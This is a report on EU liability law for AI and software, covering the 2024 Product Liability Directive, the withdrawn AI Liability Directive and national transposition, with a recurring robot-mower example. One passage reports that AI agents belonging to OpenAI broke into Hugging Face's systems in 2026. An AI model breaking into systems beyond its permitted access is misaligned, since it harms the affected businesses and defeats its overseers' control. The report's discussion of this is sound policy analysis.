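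Finally, opponents say there is little evidence that current law leaves victims uncompensated. In January 2025 Hahn told the internal market committee that many of the stakeholders she had met knew of no case that current law would fail to cover (Agence Europe, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). A group of governments led by France also pointed to a lack of relevant court cases (Bertuzzi, 2024, *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*). Czechia said it was hard to judge whether new rules were necessary without any experience of such cases. In its opinion, the committee criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical scenarios and lacking market data (summarised in Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*).

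This criticism has some merit, since the Commission could cite few real cases in 2020. France concluded that legislators should change the law only to address clearly identified difficulties.

Not all opponents of the proposal were satisfied with existing law, however. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* that by November 2024 many governments saw no added value in the proposal. But Belgium objected partly because it considered the proposal too complicated to help victims much. It thought specific rules for AI within the 2024 Directive would have been more efficient, and asked why victims of supposedly low-risk systems should get less protection.

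### The cost of another layer

The internal market committee also thought that new liability rules would cost too much, especially for small firms. *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* (Werner, 2025) describes the draft opinion by Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who prepared the committee's position. Złotowski was concerned about procedural burdens and about investors who finance lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. The draft also noted that only 8 per cent of EU businesses were using AI in 2023, 0.4 percentage points more than in 2021, while the EU's target for 2030 was 75 per cent. These figures show how slowly businesses were taking up AI, but they don't measure the effect of liability rules, which did not yet exist.

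Under the AI Act, only high-risk systems have to meet the demanding requirements. Denmark feared that if liability rules made claims easier for every kind of AI, suppliers of low-risk systems would feel pressure to adopt high-risk safeguards to protect themselves in court. The EU would then lose the main advantage of grading its rules by risk. Insurance Europe argued that the proposal would in effect treat a breach of the AI Act as automatic fault, even where national law would find none. It also expected vague disclosure conditions to encourage lawsuits, which might lead insurers to raise premiums or refuse cover.

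This would burden a small developer more than a large one, because legal advice costs much the same whether a company sells a hundred products or a million. But the Commission had also cited small firms in its 2020 case for common European rules. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the proposal in Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that a patchwork of 27 national systems would suffocate European start-ups. One of Voss's aides says in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that liability rules apply only after harm has occurred, so they do not require anyone to redesign a product.

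Voss and the committee are probably talking about different small firms. A company that sells in one country gains little from common European rules and may have to pay for advice on them, while one that sells in fifteen could save money. Both sides make general statements about small firms, but it would take data to tell which group is larger among AI developers.

In April 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Parliament's legal affairs committee that the proposed directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each member state implements a directive in its own way. She preferred regulations, and wanted the EU to apply the AI Act fully before proposing anything new, Kroet reports.

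Virkkunen's point about fragmentation counts against a directive but not against EU liability rules as such, and Voss was already arguing that the proposal should become a regulation. Insurance Europe opposed a regulation too, because it would force member states to standardise their civil law regardless of their legal traditions. It added that claimants would still look for the most favourable country after a directive, since the rest of tort law would continue to differ. Anyone who accepts the objections to both a directive and a regulation will struggle to find a form in which the EU could legislate on liability, but Virkkunen raised only the objection to a directive.

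### What happens to the injured person

None of the four safety laws requires anyone to compensate the mower's neighbour. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that fines can punish a violation without compensating its victim (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He thinks fault and causation are especially hard to prove when a system makes its own decisions.

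Supporters of existing law can reply that this is what tort law is for. Safety rules reduce accidents, and in many legal systems a breach of those rules makes a victim's claim easier to win. In the same debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already covered some aspects of liability. He also said that the Commission had supported the withdrawn proposal, but the member states' reluctance had stopped it.

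The record-keeping requirements in the new safety rules are only loosely connected to liability law. A log of the mower's decisions might show whether the update had moved the boundary. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep this log so that an authority can check whether the machine complies, but it gives the injured person no right to see it. The neighbour would have to ask a civil court, where the outcome would depend on the rules on evidence. The manufacturer also has to keep the log for only a year, while the 1985 Directive gives a victim three years to sue, so the best evidence may be gone if the victim is slow to find a lawyer.

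The case also depends on several rules that will not apply for another year or more. Kokalari, who invoked the AI Act as a full rulebook, had helped lead Parliament's work on postponing part of it. Enforcement of the parts already in force has been criticised for slow progress and a shortage of resources in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Voss has also said enforcement falls short and companies are not doing enough to keep control of their models.

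The opponents do not see the delay as a reason for more legislation. Złotowski wanted to see the effects of the AI Act and the 2024 Directive before adding to them. Older safety rules remain in force in the meantime. New liability rules would also take years to arrive. The Commission proposed the 2024 Directive in September 2022, more than four years before the first products it covers. If a new proposal took as long, it would not help people injured before about 2031. A new law is therefore unlikely to help soon, but the long wait is also a reason to start early if one will eventually be necessary.

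The shortage of court cases is harder to interpret than Hahn's remark implied, because the cost of proving a claim may deter victims from suing and insurers settle many claims privately. Opponents of a new law can fairly reply that this shows only that uncompensated victims may exist, and that the law's supporters should produce the evidence. But if cost keeps victims out of court, waiting for court cases will not produce that evidence.

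Accident reports might help show whether existing liability law compensates injured people. Manufacturers of consumer products already have to report deaths and serious injuries, and providers of high-risk AI will have to report serious incidents. Researchers could follow up a sample of those reports to find out how many of the injured people received compensation, how long it took, and how many gave up because of the cost. A high rate of compensation would be stronger evidence against new liability rules than the absence of judgments is. Checking only whether companies comply with the AI Act would not show whether injured people are compensated.

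In the summer of 2026, after Hahn spoke, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission has since been looking into agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. EU officials still defend the AI Act. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), they consider the law powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans. Jahangir reports that in Dublin in October 2026, Virkkunen repeatedly called the Act sufficient to address the risks of autonomous agents.

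She may be right about prevention, where the Commission can now demand information and impose fines. But if an agent damages a business's systems, the business still needs someone to pay for the repairs. Several members of Parliament, including Voss, see a gap in the law when companies cause harm while experimenting with their models. If the agent was still being tested, the business may struggle to show that anyone had placed a product on the market. It could sue for negligence, but a court would find little established practice by which to judge the developer's care, so such a case would be a hard test of the claim that general law is adequate.

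## The case for making software makers liable without fault: the 2024 Directive

The 2024 Directive makes software developers pay for the harm their defective products cause, even if they were careful. Its supporters argued that an injured person should not be worse off because the defect was in software rather than a physical part. Opponents of AI-specific liability rules often cite the Directive as part of the law that already protects injured people.

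The 1985 Directive makes the manufacturer liable without fault if a wheel comes off the robot mower and the blades hit the neighbour. But if a navigation app that the owner bought from another company causes the same injury, the neighbour may have to prove that somebody was careless, because lawyers disagreed about whether a separate app was a product. One stated aim in the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final text of the reform, is to give claimants "the same level of protection irrespective of the technology involved".

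This explains why code and hardware should come under the same rule, but not why that rule should be strict. To justify strict liability, the preamble repeats the 1985 claim that liability without fault is the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern production fairly. It does not discuss keeping the fault requirement and making fault easier to prove, as the Commission proposed for other AI claims in 2022. A better argument for strict liability is that the developer knows how the code works and can often change it after the sale, while the neighbour has no influence over it.

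Supporters also wanted one rule for the whole single market. The Commission had found in 2018 that only some member states had specific liability rules for defective software or services, so a developer's liability for the same app could depend on the country. The Directive forbids member states from adopting stricter or looser rules on the matters it covers, unless it expressly allows them to. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, says this departs from the 1985 Directive, which it describes as setting only minimum rules. But *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a statement to the German parliament by the Berlin law professor Wagner (2026), cites European Court of Justice rulings that already treated the 1985 rules as exhaustive within their scope. The main change is therefore that the common rule covers more.

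### What counts as a product

The Directive defines a product as any movable item, and expressly includes electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. It does not define software, but the preamble gives operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples. The Directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's device, in the cloud or as an online service. It treats software developers as manufacturers, along with providers of AI systems under the AI Act. It also covers software supplied free of charge if a company supplies it in the course of business.

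A digital manufacturing file, such as a design file for a 3D printer, is a template that a machine can follow to make an object. If an error in the file makes a printed bicycle part snap, the company that supplied the file can be liable.

Information, however, is not a product under the Directive. The preamble excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books and media files, and "the mere source code of software". The exclusion follows the European Court of Justice's *Krone* ruling, which concerned seriously wrong medical advice from a newspaper publisher. Wagner concludes that the Directive would not apply if somebody fell ill after following the same advice from a chatbot. Wagner approves because courts have to weigh freedom of information against other rights in such cases, and the concept of a defect is not suited to that.

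The boundary may be difficult to maintain. Wagner notes that the court in *Krone* relied heavily on the distinction between products and services, which the new Directive has weakened by covering some services. The preamble also says that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot produces its answer by executing software. If the same language model sent a wrong command to a robot mower, the model's developer could hardly argue that the command was only information. A patient who followed bad advice from the chatbot might argue that the only difference between the two cases is who carried out the instruction.

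The Directive generally excludes services, but it treats a related service as a component of the product. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The preamble's examples include the traffic data in a navigation system, a service that controls the temperature of a smart fridge, and a voice assistant that operates other devices. Treating these services as components largely settles the disagreement about data feeds that the Expert Group had reported, at least for feeds that a product needs in order to work. An internet connection is not a related service, because manufacturers cannot control it, but a product that becomes dangerous if it loses its connection may still be defective.

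The product's manufacturer is responsible for another company's component or related service only if that component or service is within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer must have supplied it, or authorised or consented to its supply. In the preamble's example, a company sells a smart television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from somebody else's website. The television manufacturer is liable for a defect in the app, alongside the app's developer. Merely making it technically possible to install the app, or recommending certain brands, would not have made the manufacturer liable.

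### Open-source software

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or share non-commercially. Volunteers who share their code on a public repository are therefore not liable for it. The same generally applies to non-profit organisations. But the supply is commercial, and the Directive applies, if the supplier charges for the software or uses the personal data it collects for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

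If a mower manufacturer builds a volunteer's defective code into its product, the manufacturer is liable and the volunteer is not, so the exemption does not leave the injured neighbour worse off. The exemption matters more if a user installs free software directly and there is no commercial manufacturer to sue.

The exemption has a small drafting problem. Files for 3D printers are a kind of software, but the definition of a digital manufacturing file has no exception for hobbyists, although the preamble suggests that only files from commercial suppliers should create liability. The German government copied the omission into its bill, and Wagner expects courts to read the exception into the law anyway.

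### Who has to pay

The injured person can claim from several kinds of business:

- the manufacturer of the finished product, including a company that sells it under its own brand
- the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective, if the component was within the product manufacturer's control
- if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the authorised representative, meaning someone in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing for particular tasks
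- if there is no importer or representative in the EU, the fulfilment service provider, a business that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the goods (postal and parcel companies are exempt)
- a distributor, such as a shop, if nobody can identify one of these businesses in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request
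- an online platform, on the same condition as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product

A foreign manufacturer remains liable as well, but a business within the EU is usually easier to sue.

The additions work best for physical goods. In 2019 the Expert Group warned that a customer who downloads software from a company outside the European Economic Area may have nobody to sue within it. A download needs no warehouse or parcel, so it usually has no fulfilment service provider. There may be an authorised representative if other EU legislation requires the developer to appoint one. Otherwise, much depends on whether the law treats an app store as a distributor or only as a platform. A distributor that deals directly with a foreign developer may have nobody else to name, and would then have to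 pay. A platform can avoid liability by making clear who supplies the app.

The Directive also covers a company that builds a product for its own use, from when it first uses the product in the EU in the course of business. This partly addresses the concern about AI agents that cause damage before they are sold, though a court would have to decide whether an internal test counts as putting the agent into service. The Directive would not help a company whose systems an agent had damaged, because it allows only natural persons to claim compensation for their own damage.

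Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety rules often determine which changes are substantial. If they don't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. A firm that buys used robot mowers, installs software that lets them spread weedkiller, and resells them would probably meet both conditions. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not affected, such as the original wheels. Ordinary repairers do not become manufacturers, and an owner who alters a mower for their own garden is not acting commercially.

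### Shared liability and small software firms

As under the 1985 Directive, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any one of the liable businesses, and no contract can reduce it. National law may not cap the amount either. The business that pays can then try to recover some of the money from the others under national law.

The Directive makes a concession to small software firms. A manufacturer that builds a defective software component into its product can normally reclaim compensation from the component's supplier. The manufacturer can now agree with the supplier in advance to waive that right, if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. The preamble justifies this by the need for innovation in software, and notes that some member states already allowed such agreements.

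Even with the concession, the injured person can still sue the small firm directly for the full amount. The concession also depends on the manufacturer agreeing to give up its claim, and a large manufacturer may have little reason to do so for a supplier that needs the contract.

### Time limits

The Directive keeps the three-year period for suing and the final limit of ten years, which now runs from when the product first went on the market or into service. It adds a 25-year limit for injuries that take so long to appear that the person could not sue within ten years.

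A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period once the modified product goes on the market or into service, because the law treats it as a new product. Other software updates do not restart the period, which can leave a gap for long-lived devices. Suppose the household buys its mower in January 2027 and the manufacturer is still sending updates in February 2037. If a faulty update then causes the mower to injure the neighbour, the neighbour's right under the Directive will have expired before the accident, unless the update was a substantial modification. The neighbour would have to rely on another legal basis, such as fault, even though the manufacturer still controlled the software.

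### What changed between the proposal and the final text

The Commission's proposal of September 2022 already covered software, manufacturing files, related services and online platforms, so the central decision came before the negotiations began. Parliament and the Council then changed some details. They extended the time limit for slow-developing injuries from 15 to 25 years and gave member states 24 months instead of 12 to write the Directive into national law. They also moved the exclusion of non-commercial open-source software from the preamble into the binding text, added raw materials to the definition of a product, and introduced the agreement for small software firms.

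The proposal would also have stopped member states from abolishing the development risk defence, which the 1985 Directive had let them do. The final text instead lets countries that had already removed the defence keep their rules, while others can remove it only for particular kinds of product and for reasons of public interest. The preamble says some member states might consider that the defence restricts the protection of injured people too much, which suggests that the change came from national governments.

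BEUC, the European consumer organisation, lists the Directive among its successes in *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*. Wagner describes its adoption as surprisingly quick and quiet. Parliament approved its position in March 2024, and the legislators signed the Directive that October.

### Industry's and scholars' objections

Much of the opposition in Germany came after the Directive was adopted, when the government presented its bill to implement it. The federation of German industry objected to the wider scope, including software, but welcomed the government's decision not to add stricter national rules (BDI's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026)). The internet industry association eco supported uniform liability rules but complained that the law does not define "software" or "AI" and extends the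 liability of platforms (eco's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)).

Wagner replied that companies should have complained in Brussels while legislators were still negotiating, because the German parliament must implement the Directive and cannot correct it. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted Germany to narrow the law, but it doesn't address whether the complaints were justified.

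A precise definition of software might have helped companies predict their liability, but it might also have excluded some later kind of program and reopened the dispute the Directive was meant to settle. In practice, difficulties are more likely to arise in borderline cases such as chatbot advice, where the unclear term is "information". The objection about platforms seems weaker, because a platform becomes liable only if it gives consumers the wrong impression about who is supplying the product and then fails to name a responsible business within a month. A platform that keeps proper records of its sellers should seldom be liable.

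Some German scholars object to how the Directive separates products from services. *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, a German book, says that including software brings in liability for services through the "back door", and that including related services brings it in through the front door. It also calls it questionable policy to keep the law mostly limited to physical products.

This criticism exposes a weakness in the argument for equal protection. A neighbour whose foot is cut by a gardener using an ordinary mower generally has to prove that the gardener was careless, but a neighbour cut by a robot mower because of a defect does not have to prove carelessness. The Directive thus treats bad code like a bad wheel, but still treats software differently from a person who provides the same service. Supporters can answer that a company may send identical software to thousands of homes, so one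 defect can injure many people, and that a manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers. But the Directive's test does not depend on how many copies a developer sells, so it also covers a small company that writes one program for one customer.

Business groups also complain that the rules are vague. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance, particularly on the presumptions that help claimants prove a defect and its effects. At a meeting in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that member states were implementing the Directive inconsistently and could fragment the single market (Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Their concern about inconsistency partly supports the argument for a common European rule.

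Companies may also have to pay more for insurance. Jones Day reports that insurers are already considering the new liability when they set premiums and conditions. The Directive's preamble, by contrast, predicts that legal certainty will encourage the use of new technologies. Neither source gives figures. The Commission must report on costs, benefits and the availability of insurance by 9 December 2030.

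### The missing day, and products sold before the change

The original text of the Directive applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but its closing provisions kept the 1985 Directive in force only for products placed on the market or put into service before that date. A product that first went on sale on 9 December would therefore have fallen under neither directive. On 7 May 2026 the European Union closed the gap by publishing a correction, under which the new Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Some commentary, including Jones Day's from June 2026, still gives the old date.

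Which directive applies depends on when the product was first supplied on the EU market, not when it injured somebody. In EU product law, this means the individual item rather than the model, so two identical mowers can fall under different directives if the manufacturer supplied one to a shop in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. The 1985 Directive will remain important for some time, since the ten-year limit for a product supplied in early December 2026 runs until December 2036.

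Jones Day suggests that any substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. The preamble supports this only for substantial modifications. If an update, or an AI system's continuous learning, substantially modifies a product, the law treats it as newly supplied at the time of the change. The preamble says that smaller updates do not restart the ten-year limit, which implies that they do not create a new product.

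Suppose the household bought its mower in 2025 and the manufacturer sends the faulty update in 2027. The update increases the risk but probably does not change the mower's purpose or type. The neighbour could argue that a mower that no longer stops at the boundary performs differently, in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen. If the court disagrees, the neighbour's claim stays under the 1985 Directive, and the manufacturer can argue that the defect arose after the mower went into circulation. The neighbour might also argue that the update is itself software that the manufacturer placed on the market in 2027. That argument fits the new definition of a product but is hard to reconcile with the preamble, which treats updates as components of the product they change. Courts will have to settle the question, and their answer could affect millions of connected devices already in use.

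### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. At least five of the 27 had done so by the beginning of that month. Most of the detail comes from surveys by two law firms, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe up to late November, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which covers all member states up to about August. The German parliament's website announced a vote on bill 21/4297 for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Parliament passed the law that month, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

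| Member states | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted on 16 December 2025 |
| Croatia | Adopted on 19 June 2026 (Official Gazette 69/2026) |
| Lithuania | Adopted on 25 June 2026 (Act XV-1080) |
| Slovakia | Adopted in 2026 (Act 242/2026) |
| Germany | Adopted in October 2026 (bill 21/4297) |
| Czechia | Bill in parliament since 3 September 2026, not adopted by late November |
| Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Romania, Slovenia | Drafts published, not adopted by late November 2026 |
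| Netherlands | Bill in parliament in August 2026 |
| Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Sweden | Drafts prepared by August 2026 |
| Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia | First steps taken by August 2026 |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress in August 2026 |

The surveys give different dates for Croatia's law. Reed Smith gives 7 July, but the official gazette published the law on 29 June, so the July date may be when Croatia notified the Commission. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive by 9 December, although the United Kingdom has left the EU (CMS's *Transposition Time*).

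Until a country passes its national law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Bulgaria plans to avoid this problem by applying its law retroactively to products supplied after 8 December. The Slovenian draft would cover only products that go on the market after the law enters into force, and the Polish draft has a similar rule. If either country adopts its law late without changing that rule, a mower that goes on sale there in January 2027 could remain under the old rules, even though the Directive requires the new ones.

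### Where national rules differ

The Directive allows some differences between national laws. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. National law also determines how much an injured person receives for pain and suffering.

Other differences are harder to justify. Under the Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if, among other things, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it. The Swedish and Finnish drafts left out the word "excessive", which could help claimants there. Jones Day found that Lithuania's draft did not require psychological harm to be medically recognised. Denmark wants to keep its rule that a distributor, such as a shop, must prove it was not at fault once the injured person has proved the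 damage, the defect and the link between them. The Danish government argues that this is a separate form of fault-based liability, which the Directive leaves to national law.

Germany intended to follow the Directive exactly, but its first draft went further on one point. The Directive stops a manufacturer from using the later-defect defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update, a related service or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The draft omitted the condition about control. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that this would make manufacturers liable for more than the Directive requires.

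Even identical liability rules would not give injured people the same chance in court, because countries have different rules for group claims. Wolf Theiss reports that a representative action over a defective product needs at least 50 consumers in Austria, 20 in Slovakia and 10 in Czechia. If a faulty update injured 15 people in each country, only the Czech group would be large enough.

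## The case for keeping fault and easing proof: the AI Liability Directive proposal

The 2024 Directive helps people injured by a defective product, but not businesses that suffer damage or anyone harmed by the careless use of an AI system that has no defect. Those claims usually depend on national fault rules. On 28 September 2022, the day it proposed the 2024 Directive, the European Commission also proposed making fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved.

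In this second proposal, for a directive on AI liability, the Commission addressed the one problem it thought AI posed for fault rules. If a machine acts on its own between a person's careless act and an injury, the injured person may be able to prove the carelessness and the injury but still lose, because nobody can show that one led to the other. The Commission wanted to remove that obstacle and leave the rest of national law alone. Each country would still decide what counted as fault, which losses to compensate and how convinced a court had to be, and could keep rules that were more generous to claimants.

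The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) illustrates the problem with a company running a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city. One robot fails to recognise a colourful pushchair in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner, drives into it and injures the baby. The vision software may have made a mistake, the company may have failed to install an update, the employee supervising the fleet may have been inattentive, or someone may have attacked the robot's sensors. Even an expert with access to the logs would probably be unable to trace the collision to one input. The parents might therefore prove that the company had skipped an update, but not that the update would have prevented the accident.

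Trying to prove it would also be expensive. An economic study for the Commission estimated that, in Austria, AI would add about €6,500 to the minimum lawyers' fees in a liability case and about €58,000 to the maximum.

The Commission considered making defendants disprove their fault, but decided that this would expose companies to too much liability and might slow innovation. It chose the milder measures of court-ordered disclosure and rebuttable presumptions instead.

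### Getting hold of the evidence

Article 3 of the proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. Courts could have addressed the order to the system's provider, another business with a provider's duties, or a professional user. The AI Act requires companies to keep records on high-risk systems but gives victims no right to see them.

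A victim who had not yet sued could seek a disclosure order only after asking the company for the evidence and being refused. The victim also had to give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. Once a case had begun, the claimant could get evidence from a company that was not being sued only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. The court always had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate and take trade secrets into account.

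If a defendant ignored an order to disclose evidence during the case, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could rebut this presumption. Refusing a victim's private request for evidence before the case would not trigger the presumption.

Article 3 would also have let courts order a company to preserve evidence, but only for a claimant who had already sued. A victim still deciding whether to sue could not have used it to stop a company from deleting its logs once it no longer had to keep them.

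### Linking the fault to the machine's behaviour

A fault-based claim over AI has to connect three things: the defendant's fault, the system's output and the damage. An output might be a steering command, and failing to produce one, such as a warning, counted too. Article 4 let the court presume the link between the fault and the output, on three conditions:

1. The claimant had proved, or the court had presumed under Article 3, that the defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred. Failing to file paperwork with an authority would not be enough.
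2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. The Commission's example was a person who breaches a duty to keep an AI system within a certain area, after which the system causes damage outside it.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

The first condition was stricter for claims against the provider of a high-risk system. The claimant had to prove one of five breaches of the AI Act: poor training data; insufficient transparency; a design that prevented effective human oversight; inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity; or failure to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system immediately. For claims against a professional user of such a system, it was enough to prove that the user had disregarded the instructions or fed the system irrelevant data.

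Even when all three conditions were met, there were further limits.

| Type of claim | When the court could presume the link |
|---|---|
| High-risk system | Unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove it |
| Any other AI system | Only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove it |
| Defendant using any AI system privately | Only if the defendant had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had been required and able to set them and failed to do so |

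The limit on the presumption for high-risk systems gave companies a reason to keep and share good records, because a claimant with good evidence did not need it. The defendant could also rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage.

### How this would affect the mower's owner

Suppose the neighbour with the injured foot sues the household that owns the robot mower. If the household only switched the mower on and used it as intended, the court could not presume anything against it. The Commission deliberately protected private users who only start a product that is supposed to be safe.

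The result could be different if the instructions told the owner to mark the unfenced boundary in an app and the owner never did. A court might well find that this breached a duty of care towards the neighbour. The injury happened outside the permitted area, as in the Commission's example, so the breach probably influenced where the mower went. The neighbour would have to prove that the mower steered itself across the boundary and cut the foot. The owner would lose the protection for private users, because the owner was responsible for setting the mower's area.

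If the mower was not a high-risk system, the neighbour would also have to persuade the court that the remaining link was excessively difficult to prove. The neighbour seems likely to succeed, since nobody can tell by looking at the mower whether the missing boundary, the mower's learning or the update sent it next door.

The owner could then escape liability by showing that the faulty update would have made the mower ignore even a marked boundary. The best evidence would be the manufacturer's logs, but Article 3 allowed only claimants and potential claimants to request disclosure. The owner would have had to rely on whatever disclosure national procedure offered.

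If the neighbour sued the manufacturer, a product liability claim would usually be better than a fault claim because it does not require proof of fault. The proposal would not have helped the neighbour if neither the owner nor the manufacturer had been careless. The same is true of the patient in the Expert Group's surgical robot example.

### The Commission's evidence

The Commission compared three options. The first was to ease the burden of proof. The second added strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, with compulsory insurance. The third, which the Commission chose, was to ease the burden of proof at once and review the need for strict liability and insurance five years after the transposition deadline. It waited partly because the products most likely to need strict liability were not yet widely available.

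The proposal's economic case began with a 2020 survey of European companies. Among those that planned to use AI but had not yet done so, liability was the most important external obstacle, cited by 43 per cent. The survey did not show that making claims easier would reassure these companies. Those afraid of paying damages might become more hesitant if victims were more likely to win. The Commission answered that companies can plan for and insure against predictable liability.

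The economic study estimated that harmonised liability rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7 per cent, compared with no EU action. The Commission also expected an additional €500 million to €1.1 billion in market value in 2025.

The second figure is much less reliable than it looks. The Commission estimated that legal uncertainty and differing national rules would affect between €10.2 billion and €21.3 billion of the EU's AI market in 2025. Five per cent of those amounts is about €510 million and €1.07 billion, so the second figure's range seems to come from applying the lower percentage to both. The market estimates relied on two commercial reports, which put the AI market in 2021 at €5.4 billion and €15.5 billion.

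The European Commission acknowledged that it could not precisely quantify the economic effect of the uncertainty "due to a lack of data". There were no court cases yet, and most of the relevant products were not on the market. The figures are therefore best read as a rough guess at the benefit if the directive did make national rules more alike.

That assumption is open to doubt. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, points out that companies would still have needed experts on each country's tort law, because the proposal left the main liability rules unchanged. It concludes that the proposal would have helped victims more than businesses. In *AI Liability* (2024), a brief for the German think tank cep, Kullas and Harta question whether the proposal would benefit the single market at all. They argue that rules on evidence may affect a company's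 profits, but not its production costs or its ability to sell a product in another country.

In July 2024 Commission staff circulated an updated version of the proposal that replaced "users" with "deployers" and made other changes to match the final AI Act. They did not change the economic estimates, even though the 2024 Directive was about to remove some of the same uncertainty.

The public consultation drew 233 responses, from 21 member states and some countries outside the EU. About 60 per cent of respondents thought EU action to ease the burden of proof was necessary and justified, and 25 per cent disagreed. Companies were evenly split, with around 40 per cent on each side. But 35 of the 85 business respondents agreed that victims could find it difficult to prove a claim over opaque and complex AI, and only 24 disagreed. Since people chose whether to respond, these figures are better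 evidence of who supported the idea than of how common the problem was.

Authorities from only five member states responded, and they disagreed with one another, which was a warning sign. The Commission then held a workshop for member states, but the great majority would neither support nor oppose the plan.

### Too little help, or too much interference

Some critics thought the proposal was too weak because victims still had to prove fault. Disclosure was meant to make this easier but applied only to high-risk systems. Kullas and Harta thought disclosure was worth considering for all AI systems, since the evidence can be just as hard to obtain. Verfassungsblog also warned that having to show a "plausible" claim could overwhelm potential claimants. Victims would need some evidence before they could ask for the rest, and neither "plausible" nor "excessively difficult" was clearly defined.

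The proposal also excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that the damage could be traced to the person's decision in the ordinary way. But people often follow a machine's recommendation without checking it. Verfassungsblog suggests, as do Kullas and Harta, that courts could have narrowed this exclusion by following the European Court of Justice's *Schufa* ruling. There the court treated an automated credit score as a decision in its own right because banks relied on it so heavily.

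Kullas and Harta approved of the presumption about causation but thought that disclosure before a lawsuit intruded disproportionately on national procedure. They feared that companies might use it to get information about a competitor's product. They also objected that only the claimant's side could ask for disclosure, although defendants sometimes need evidence too. The example of the mower's owner supports this last objection, but legislators could have met it by giving defendants the same right. The complaint about intrusion is weaker, since EU law already requires disclosure in competition and intellectual property cases, though not necessarily before a lawsuit.

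Governments objected most to the proposal's overlap with the 2024 Directive. According to the legal site LexBlog, many asked whether they needed both. The overlap was considerable for a person injured by a defective product, because the 2024 Directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But the AI Liability Directive would have covered any victim and any loss recognised by national fault rules. Unlike the 2024 Directive, it could have helped a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory recruitment system, or a company harmed by another company's careless use of AI.

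### Parliament's own study

Parliament's legal affairs committee was dissatisfied with the Commission's analysis and asked Parliament's research service for another. In the resulting study, published in September, the legal scholar Hacker (2024) found that the Commission had not explored all the options and had cut short its cost-benefit analysis, especially of strict liability.

Hacker concluded that the EU still needed AI liability rules. Discrimination was one of the gaps in the 2024 Directive, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. Hacker recommended extending the proposed directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and discussed combining fault-based with strict liability. The study also recommended replacing the proposed directive with a regulation on software liability.

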